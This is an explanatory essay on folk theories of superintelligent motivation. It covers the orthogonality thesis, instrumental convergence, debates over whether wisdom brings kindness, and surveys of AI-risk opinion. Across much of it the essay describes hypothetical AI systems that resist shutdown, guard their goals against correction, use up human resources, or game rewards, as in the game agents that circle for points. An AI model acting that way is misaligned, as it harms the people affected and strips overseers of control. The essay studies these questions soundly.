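# Folk theories of superintelligent motivation and their effect on public judgments of AI risk

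## Predicting the motives of a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Neither does a large company, which can do things no single person can but is not integrated enough to count as one mind.

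Although no one has encountered a superintelligence, people have views about whether one would be dangerous. Each view includes a guess, often unstated, about what the machine would want. The guess matters because a machine that could cure ageing or disarm a nuclear power would be good to have if it cared about people, but terrible if it cared about something else and people were in the way. Psychologists and survey researchers have begun to study these guesses and whether they change how much danger people see or what laws they would support.

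Cognitive scientists call such everyday models folk theories, or intuitive theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines them as informal, usually incomplete understandings of a domain that people form without instruction and use to explain and predict. In folk physics, the classic case, many people reason as if a moving ball contained a force that gradually runs out, which is closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. People can apply folk theories of minds on very little evidence. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of simple geometric shapes moving, and the adults saw chasing and fear.

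Experts have folk theories too. Professional astronomers take longer to verify a statement about orbits when it contradicts the intuition that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. A person can also hold two contradictory folk theories without noticing until someone asks about both at once. Someone might well be sure that a program wants nothing and also expect a very advanced program to fight anyone who tries to switch it off.

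A folk theory can still be true. Most people predict the behavior of dogs rather well because they have been able to check their theory against many dogs. There has been no superintelligence to check a theory against, so a wrong theory of its motives can last as long as a correct one.

The everyday theory of minds is called folk psychology, a term philosophers use in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* distinguishes the capacity to predict and explain behaviour, a theory in the brain that might underlie this capacity, and the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would endorse. The platitudes are the easiest of these to study with surveys, but a person's quick reaction to a story about a machine may draw on something they would never put into words.

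People also apply folk psychology to things that are not human. This is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or motives to something non-human. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of someone who complains that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate. It also borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes old science-fiction magazine covers that sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently not asked why a giant bug would find a woman attractive, and had treated attractiveness as a fact about her when it depends on who is looking. It is easy to make the same mistake about goals and assume that a goal every human finds boring is boring in itself.

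Researchers also measure a related tendency called mind perception, the extent to which people attribute feelings, thoughts and intentions to an entity. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. They rated the AIs' capacity to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and ants, and ChatGPT as about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. People who expect a superintelligence to be kind or power-hungry are therefore probably not just extrapolating from the mind they see in a chatbot.

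### Goals, intelligence and morality

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one, as most people want money for what it buys. In his best-known example, which relies on this difference, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine, which has no grudge against humanity and no goal that would make it stop, turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

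The example rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a machine could be highly intelligent even if its only final goal was to make paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, not which goals developers will actually produce. Smarter systems could still behave better in practice, for example because their developers trained them to. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth must care about it.

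Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. A machine built to make paperclips cannot make them if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it does not fear death. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi has the same reason. Bostrom's list of such means also includes better technology, more intelligence, more resources and protection of the agent's final goals from change. How much this applies to real systems is disputed, partly because some AI researchers expect future systems to have no goals of their own.

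The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, distinguish moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence is the ability to understand, predict and explain what people count as right and wrong. They measured it by asking how much an agent knows about moral norms, how well it can foresee good and bad outcomes, and whether it can justify what it did. Moral motivation is caring about doing right, which they measured by asking how much the agent cares about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Humans can have moral competence without much moral motivation. For example, some people with psychopathy understand moral norms quite well but feel little motivation to follow them.

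Much of the confusion about superintelligence comes from failing to separate understanding ethics from being motivated to act ethically. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of working out correct answers, but he still thought that its designers would have to give it friendly motives. A superintelligence that understood ethics better than we do could therefore still pursue a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. Concluding that a system is morally better because it is more intelligent can be called the intelligence–morality inference. It relies on a step from intelligence to motivation, which is much more contentious than the step from intelligence to competence.

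### The main folk models

Seven models of what a superintelligence would want recur in essays, survey questions and the objections that writers on AI risk report hearing. The table lists each model with the experience it seems to be based on.

| Folk model | Everyday experience behind it | Danger it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kind because wise | People who grow more considerate as they learn and reflect | Low, and lower the smarter the machine |
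| Bored | Clever people who tire of repetitive work | Low: the machine drops a goal like paperclips |
| Too sophisticated for petty goals | Cultivated adults who have outgrown crude ambitions | Low, if the loftier goals leave room for people |
| Indifferent | Powerful people who take no notice of the weak; people who step over ants | Low if the machine leaves humans alone, high if it uses up what they need |
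| Dominating | Ambitious people, rivalry for status, conquest | High |
| Survival-seeking | Animals and people who fight for their lives | High, above all when humans try to switch the machine off |
| Without wants | Ordinary tools and software | Low from the machine itself; the danger lies in users and faults |

The model of kindness through wisdom has the most elaborate defenders. *Solace*, an online essay about superintelligence and goodness, cites the researcher Miraca Gross, who found extraordinarily high moral reasoning in one-in-ten-thousand gifted children, and extends the pattern to large language models. As the essay presents it, Gross's evidence comes mostly from a test of moral reasoning, which is closer to competence than to motivation, though she also remarked on the children's concern for social justice. Another essay, *The Superwisdom Thesis*, reaches a similar conclusion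 by a more philosophical argument, that reasoning and evaluation are one capacity and a superintelligence is therefore wise by nature.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares encounter this model often enough that the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page on it titled *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*. Another page, *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, discusses boredom using the example of a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes instead of paperclips. People who expect the machine to get bored think it will give up the cubes because they are tedious, while people who expect it to become sophisticated think it will consider them beneath it. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have any of the traits people associate with intellectual development, such as refined taste, humility and the renunciation of material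 greed.

People draw opposite conclusions from the idea that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us. An imagined objector in *But why would the AI kill us?* repeatedly hopes that the machine might just decide to leave humanity alone. Soares also assumes indifference, but he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such machines use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The two sides can agree about motives but differ over what the machine would need, so a survey with only the question "would it care about us?" would not distinguish between them.

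The survival-seeking model is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence because both predict that the machine will protect itself. In the folk version, the machine wants to live, as an animal does. In Bostrom's version, it may put no value on its own survival but protect itself anyway because surviving helps it achieve another goal, such as making paperclips. People who hold the folk theory can therefore make the same prediction as experts for a reason the experts reject.

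The machine without wants is the only model in the table based on objects rather than living things, and specialists are divided over it. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts who held the tool view believed that future AI will have no goals of its own, and they tended to think that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system. Those who held the agent view believed that it will have goals, and they tended to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

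### From motives to policy

If folk theories of motivation affect politics, they presumably do so by shaping how dangerous people think a superintelligence would be, which in turn shapes the policies they support. Someone who thinks that wisdom brings kindness would see little to fear in a wiser machine, and so little reason to slow its development, whereas someone who expects machines to seek power would see a threat and favour a ban.

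This inference can fail at either step, though. When Myers and Everett described an AI as highly intelligent, people rated it as more moral, but in one of their experiments people did not rate it as any less dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect an intelligent machine to be both good and powerful, and that the second expectation offsets the first. If so, many people could sincerely believe that a more intelligent AI would be more moral without seeing it as less dangerous.

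The link between seeing AI as dangerous and supporting regulation is no more reliable. A person may fear AI but oppose regulation because they distrust the government that would carry it out. Another may have no opinion about what a superintelligence would want but support strict rules because of concerns about jobs or privacy. Support also matters less than it appears to, because policymakers attend to how highly the public ranks a problem among its other worries. Political scientists call this salience, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) treats it separately from approval of regulation. Even plausible links need testing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a common fear among commentators, that talk of extinction would distract the public from the present harms of AI. The University of Zurich reported that people who had seen apocalyptic warnings stayed alert to present threats.

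Readers can use written arguments to examine the reasoning behind a folk theory of superintelligent motivation and check whether it holds, but not to estimate how many people share it. The essays of people who have thought hard about superintelligence are a poor guide to the views of survey respondents who have thought about it for a few seconds.

Surveys show which beliefs about AI go together. Surveys of experts often collect p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. The estimates in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) run from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky, with low estimates accompanying the tool view and high estimates the agent view. This pattern is consistent with beliefs about machine motives shaping perceived risk, but it would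 also appear if people first decided how worried to be and then picked a theory of motives to match. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines the next step, from perceived risk to policy support. In its sample of 1,099 American adults, perceived risk predicted support for slowing or banning advanced AI better than trust in government, companies or the technology did. Its risk questions covered extinction and harm to people but not what the AI would want, so the study doesn't test whether beliefs about motives affect perceived risk.

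In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different short descriptions and then compare their judgments. Myers and Everett told some participants that experts had rated a machine named OmegaAI extremely high in intelligence and told others that its intelligence was very low. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the answers must come from the description. The method is artificial, since participants judge a fictional machine and have to accept the description as true. The setting also matters, because the participants lived in the UK and the data record, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, dates the collection to 2023, when far fewer people had used a capable AI system.

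Persuasion studies come closest to real argument, because they measure opinions before and after people hear a case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the median estimate of existential risk after the event was 70%. Attendees at such a talk are unlikely to be representative of the public, and they are exposed to more than a theory of motives, including the speaker's manner and the mood of the room. To show that beliefs about motives affect judgments of AI risk, a study would have to change those beliefs while keeping the rest of the message the same, and then measure both the danger people see and the policies they support.

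## Would a wiser machine be kinder?

The belief that wisdom brings kindness is much older than computers. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, held that nobody does wrong knowingly. Kant thought that more rational beings would see more clearly what is moral and would also be better motivated to do it, at least as the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarise him. Few people who expect a superintelligence to be kind have worked out an argument for it, and Myers and Everett describe the link between intelligence and morality as an unspoken assumption. But there is an argument, and in its strongest form it has four premises:

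1. There are moral truths, and they do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. No stronger motive would override that one.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would behave morally whatever its designers intended. A machine built to make paperclips would eventually work out that killing people is wrong and stop doing it.

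In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls roughly this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with the claims that any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn those truths and that knowing them must compel it to act. The last claim covers the last two premises. The package is a tall order because all of its premises must be true together, and philosophers are divided over both realism and the claim that moral knowledge motivates. If each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. Even that may be too high, because realists are more likely than other philosophers to deny that moral judgements motivate by themselves.

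### Moral truths and whether a machine would find them

Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis take no position on moral realism. Stuart Armstrong sets the question aside in *General Purpose Intelligence* because no experiment can currently settle it, and he wants to know what motivations programmers could actually put into a machine. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to refuse to detonate because people will die. Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

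Müller and Cannon think the subject is harder to avoid. If no goal is better than any other, a machine that reflects on its goals cannot discover a better one, and the orthogonality thesis holds. But in that case, they argue, people who warn about extinction should admit that they are relativists and have no way even to discuss extinction with someone who would welcome it. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is very sceptical of moral realism but says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. He seems right, since many people doubt that morality is objective and still argue about it.

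Müller and Cannon's main argument is about the second premise, discovery. The usual case for existential risk from AI combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both claims but think "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI would need general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, to get out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. People with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

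Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk expect such a program to have thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not the thought that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

Häggström replies that a program can consider whether some goals are better than others, since humans can, but that whether it concludes they are should depend on whether this is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to reach false conclusions. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, all else being equal, and a very intelligent program would notice this. If "better" instead means "more in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the program could work out that killing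 everyone would be worse and still do it, because it does not care about the Ten Commandments.

This answers Müller and Cannon only if no sense of "better" binds every agent regardless of what the agent wants. Häggström admits this, saying that most of his own reasoning fails if the Tall Order is true.

Bostrom has a different reason for doubting that a superintelligence must discover moral truths. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes the pain bothers him as much as it would anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning, and the man could still be superb at both.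 A machine could likewise be superb at both and lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral truths fully. This possibility is in slight tension with Bostrom's other view that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, but the machine would not need the missing faculty to outmanoeuvre us.

### From knowing to caring

Philosophers call the third premise moral internalism, or motivational internalism. Its strong form is that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason or some motivation to do it. Many internalists accept only a weaker version, for instance that this is true of people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. The weaker versions don't help much in predicting how a superintelligence would behave, since it may not be psychologically normal.

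The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, therefore grants the strong version, the hardest one for his case, and argues that it still offers no protection. His argument relies on the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but is completely unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of ethics who publishes excellent papers and gives friends sound moral advice, but has no motivation to follow any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor's statements are genuine moral judgements. On their view, someone who says "I ought to keep my promise" and feels nothing is either using "ought" to report what other people consider obligatory, or does not really have the concept.

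If the professor were a superintelligence, it might say killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism does not rule this out. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

The argument for the kind machine therefore relies on two meanings of "grasp". If grasping a moral truth means being able to state it, defend it and apply it to new cases, a superintelligence would surely grasp it but might not care about it. If grasping also requires being moved by the truth, a machine that grasped it would care, but a superintelligence might not grasp it. A defender of the argument needs one meaning that makes both premises true. One candidate is a kind of understanding that nobody could have without being moved, as perhaps nobody can fully understand another person's pain and remain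 indifferent to it. The idea has some merit, but the defender would have to show that a machine could not become superintelligent without this kind of understanding.

Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on David Hume's theory of motivation, though many people assume it does. Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone and that action always requires a desire as well. If he was right, the third premise is false and the argument fails. Bostrom welcomes this support, but he says the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A machine might never acquire those beliefs, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. Designers might also build something so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

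That last possibility challenges the fourth premise, which has received the least attention and may be the weakest of the four. People often act against their moral beliefs. Someone can sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong, feel bad about it, and still eat it. Müller and Cannon discuss this under its traditional name, weakness of will, and ask whether an AI that lacked motivation would be a threat at all. But the machine that worries Bostrom is highly motivated, and its only goal is to make paperclips.

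### Why a machine might keep a bad goal

A machine that knew what was right might be able to change its goals. Müller and Cannon think people brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this aim and give it up, and they expect that a superintelligence could do the same.

Dung agrees that it could. Bostrom's superintelligence that wants only paperclips knows better than any human what it morally ought to do, and it has the technical ability to replace its goal with a moral one. But only the prospect of more paperclips can motivate it, and if it came to care about people, it would make fewer. It therefore has no reason, given its current goal, to change that goal, even though it knows the goal is immoral.

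Dung's (2024) summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win. He has a good reason to keep that wish, because if it changed, he might join the other side and his old team would be more likely to lose.

An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom mentions that an agent might adopt keeping agreements as a final goal so that others can trust it. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's source code. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the maximiser adopts the captor's goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. The maximiser changes its goal because accepting will leave more paperclips.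 In neither case does the agent change its goals because it has discovered that they are wrong.

The obvious objection is that people do revise what they ultimately want, even when nobody threatens them. Dung replies first that the final goals of humans may really be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing as it stands, because hunger strikers override the drive to eat, although they do stay hungry. He also replies that the goals of many current AI systems come from a training process that is independent of their reasoning, which may not be true of people. If so, the orthogonality thesis could be true of machines but not of people.

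Häggström takes a less flattering view of humans, suggesting that we try out one life goal after another because we are confused about what we want, whereas the machine knows what it wants. He thinks the closest human approximation to its dedication is a heroin addict who robs his old mother. Müller and Cannon would presumably reply that the addict is a poor model of intelligence, and that this supports their argument.

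The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile, and switch to doing that. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips, which the Tall Order, if true, would rule out.

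Dung's argument shows that reflection will not make an agent give up a goal if nothing else can motivate it. Whether anyone will build such an agent is a separate question. A machine with several vague and conflicting aims might well revise some of them in light of others, as people do. The aims it ended up with would still depend on the ones it started with, so intelligence alone is not a reason to expect kindness.

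### Cooperation and coherence

Two other arguments that a wiser machine would be kinder do not require moral truths that motivate by themselves. One appeals to self-interest. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that any intelligence with enough foresight would see that selfishness works only briefly. Waser (2014) writes in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* that before long "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

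In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to benevolence: the machine might find it useful to be good to us, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that all three are insufficient, or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring them about. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports a talk in which Joshua Fox argued that the first kind of benevolence exists because others can monitor, punish and reward us, and that we may not be able to do any of this to a superintelligence.

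The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008) had already noticed the same gap in Waser's argument in *Ethics as an Attractor*. He accepts that ethics may be an attractor, meaning that a society that almost has ethics will tend to develop it, but only when its members are roughly equal in ability. An oppressed class in a human society can eventually revolt because its members are about as capable as their oppressors. When agents are very unequal, Goertzel thinks it more likely that each group will treat its own members ethically and the stronger group will exploit the weaker.

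Waser replied in the comments that slavery ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because the enslaved revolted. Goertzel answered that slavery was not a good example, since enslaved people were never much less capable than anyone else. His answer seems decisive against the analogy. People gain a lot from trading with each other, but a machine that can do everything we can do at lower cost may gain nothing from trading with us.

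By 2014, Waser had come partly round to his critics' view. He still believed that many diverse minds would outperform a single immense one, so sociability would eventually win. But he conceded that a badly designed intelligence could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem", and he thought that our moral sense, not our rationality, keeps humans in check. He therefore wanted designers to give machines moral emotions that the machines could not remove, which would be unnecessary if intelligence were enough to make them kind.

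The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues from coherence instead. He begins with how hard it is to say what a paperclip is. It is unclear whether the term covers staples, a clip 20 nanometres long, a clip that would snap if anybody used it, or a clip with no paper left to hold. Programmers could never answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

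But it is puzzling how anyone could learn a final goal. Learning requires a standard of success, and if the machine uses a standard to correct its final goal, that standard looks like the real final goal. Petersen's solution is to let the machine aim at overall coherence among its beliefs and possible goals. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning without being a goal in its own right.

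A coherent agent has to keep its plans consistent over time. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, a woman invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. To avoid this conflict with itself, an agent must treat its future selves as partners. Petersen argues that for software that can copy and modify itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He also treats the machine's human designers as its ancestors. Their goals are connected with everyone else's, so a coherent machine would take all of our goals into account when it worked out its own. He suggests that doing so plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

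The argument looks weakest at its backward step. An agent has an obvious reason to make sure its successors share its goals, since they will be carrying them out, but it has no such reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced it. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many of them use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, and he allows that his argument would not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to specify exactly. He also rejects the stronger view, which he traces to Kant, that being a consistent agent is enough to make one ethical. It seems that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could still be perfectly consistent.

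### What a moral machine might do with people

Even if all these objections fail and a superintelligence does become moral, it might not be kind to us. Its kindness would require a fifth premise, that morality favours our survival, and some of the people most sympathetic to the idea of a benevolent superintelligence doubt this. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, imagines a mind with a godlike ability to take the perspective of others. He thinks such a mind would no more favour humans in particular than it would favour Aryans, and he finds it unclear how it could want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth at all.

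Häggström recalls a more precise version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, so the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would then turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium and humans keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon also say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they don't advocate it.

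People who find it reassuring that a superintelligence would be wise seem to imagine that it would agree with them. But if a far greater mind could discover moral truths that we could not, some of them might be very unwelcome.

### Possible minds and likely minds

The weak orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent mind could have more or less any goals. The strong thesis is that we should expect such minds in practice, because intelligence has little influence on the goals a machine ends up with. Bostrom's version is the weak one.

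The case for the weak thesis is very good. Armstrong restricts it to goals that are not impossibly complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence, since a machine whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that would pursue any reward signal equally well. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power, so he turns to a more realistic example. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only gives accurate answers to questions about the world, connected to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The lesser AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. The combined system is a superintelligence with a silly goal. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible has to deny that an oracle could ever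 be built, or else explain why its answers would stop working for an agent with that goal.

Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligences built by humans would converge on a few goals. Designers with immoral aims who suspected that cleverer machines tend to become moral would try everything they knew to prevent that change, so the claim is true only if machines would converge despite those efforts.

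None of this shows what to expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay for the effective altruism community, criticizes people for defending the weak thesis and then assuming the strong one. It is possible to build a bridge out of glass, but we can't infer from this that the next bridge will be glass. In the author's small poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples were tiny and the questions ambiguous, but the results suggest that the thesis's name confuses people who use it.

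Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and nearly all of them would rather not kill everyone. This undercuts a common argument for the strong thesis, which is that a superintelligence would be very unlikely to have goals compatible with human life because only a minute fraction of all possible goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists other reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together. The easiest way to build a very intelligent machine may be to copy the human brain, and the copy would keep many of our motives. A machine may also be unable to model social life well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

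The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, defends something like this last idea. Railton suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If they do, removing a machine's moral sensitivity would damage its intelligence, and most superintelligences would turn out moral even though immoral ones were possible. Dung treats this as a claim about moral ability and replies that ability is different from motivation. That reply may be too quick, because Railton writes of being "appropriately responsive" to ethical considerations, which could include acting on them. How a machine acquires such responsiveness is a question about training that a definition can't answer.

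Dung's own evidence for a version of the strong thesis comes from training. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to obtain as much of it as possible. They can swap one reward for another and get a system that is just as skilled at pursuing the new one. Some programs that play video games have found ways to collect points without playing properly, such as by moving in circles indefinitely, and getting better at the game did not lead them to give up this pointless behavior. Dung considers it an open question whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward, and he is not sure that his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

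Häggström describes a possibility between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order, which he credits to Armstrong. If a machine's final goal can change as the machine reflects, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it would settle on the one morality prescribes. In the intermediate case, it could settle on any of several goals, some good for humans and some terrible. Intelligence would then limit the machine's goals without making it safe, and developers would have to start it with a goal close to one of the good ones.

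The strong thesis is therefore much less secure than the weak one. How reassuring the weak thesis is depends on how many superintelligences there will be and which comes first. Even if nine out of ten turned out kind, the tenth might do lasting harm before the others stopped it.

### Intelligence and good behaviour in humans

People who expect a more intelligent machine to be kinder often point to humans as evidence. Studies of crime tend to find that people with higher IQ scores commit fewer offences and are less violent. The correlation is modest, though, and obeying the law is not the same as being kind. Criminal records also miss offenders who were intelligent enough to avoid being caught.

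Some writers look at exceptional minds instead. Dung's summary cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong also considers scientists but comes to the opposite conclusion. He describes Darwin as humane, Newton as vindictive and Wernher von Braun as amoral, and he lists the physicist Philipp Lenard and the terrorist Ted Kaczynski among scientists who did real evil. Neither man offers data, and anyone can pick a dozen famous scientists to support either view. Aaronson's example has a further problem, because the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics in 1933, and many of the scientists who left Germany needed no special moral insight to see that they should go.

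Research on psychopathy doesn't settle the matter either. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral and general learning are connected, while Dung mentions them as possible real-life amoralists. Both could be right about different people, or about different parts of the same person's mind.

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and good behavior in humans would tell us little about machines unless we knew what caused it. Intelligent people may commit fewer crimes because they have better jobs and more to lose, or because they are better at foreseeing punishment. These causes would not carry over to a machine that nobody could punish. The correlation might also come from stable families that help children do well on tests and stay out of trouble, in which case intelligence is not what makes them behave. Or intelligent people might be better at thinking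 through the consequences of a concern for others that they already have. A machine would get this benefit only if it already had that concern. Railton's explanation would transfer most directly, since he thinks that moral sensitivity and intelligence may develop together in any learner.

The range of human minds is also narrow. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be but whose brains are nearly identical. Everyone in these comparisons shares an evolutionary history that gave humans social emotions. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that this shared origin supports two opposite conclusions. Minds that arise in some other way might lack our motives entirely. Or perhaps only a process much like the one that produced us can produce high intelligence, in which case the machines would resemble us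 more than Bostrom expects.

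## Boredom, sophistication and indifference

People would survive a superintelligence that wasn't kind if it lost interest in a goal that threatened them, never had such a goal, or pursued its goals elsewhere. Those who expect one of these outcomes rely on familiar experience, such as a clever person's boredom with a dull job, and don't need a theory of moral truth.

### Boredom

Yudkowsky and Soares often hear the boredom model as an objection to their example of an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes: "Wouldn't the AI get bored of that eventually?" On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that the human love of fun is an accident of our biology and ancestry, and that an AI is very unlikely to share it. If an AI did get bored, they expect different things would bore it.

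Even humans disagree about what is boring. Another of Bostrom's imaginary machines has the goal of calculating the digits of pi. That sounds unbearable to most people, but some mathematicians have built their own supercomputers to do it.

Some critics give a better argument for boredom. Any learner has to divide its time between the best method it has found so far and others that might be better. A learner that never tried anything new would get stuck with the first method that worked. Boredom may be evolution's rough solution to this problem, in which case a superintelligence would need a solution too, and presumably a better one. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) connects human boredom with the same choice. Experiments have found that people's boredom depends on how informative a task is and on what else they think they could be doing, and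 that people who are more bored explore more.

A standard rule for exploring shows what this kind of boredom would do to a machine that makes cubes. The rule, which Missing Chapters, an interactive website, explains using slot machines, gives each method a score and always picks the method with the highest one:

score = mean + c · √(ln t / n)

The mean is the method's average payoff so far, n is how many times the agent has tried the method, and t is the total number of tries across all methods. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and the constant c sets its size. A method's bonus shrinks as the agent uses it and slowly grows while the agent uses others.

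Suppose the agent has made 100 tries with two methods, and c is 5.

| Method | Mean cubes per try | Tries | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 3.4 | 12.4 |

The agent counts cubes throughout. It switches to B, although A has produced more cubes per try, because it has much less data on B. Someone watching might think it had got tired of A. If B keeps producing nine cubes per try, B's score will fall below A's after 16 more tries, and the agent will go back to A.

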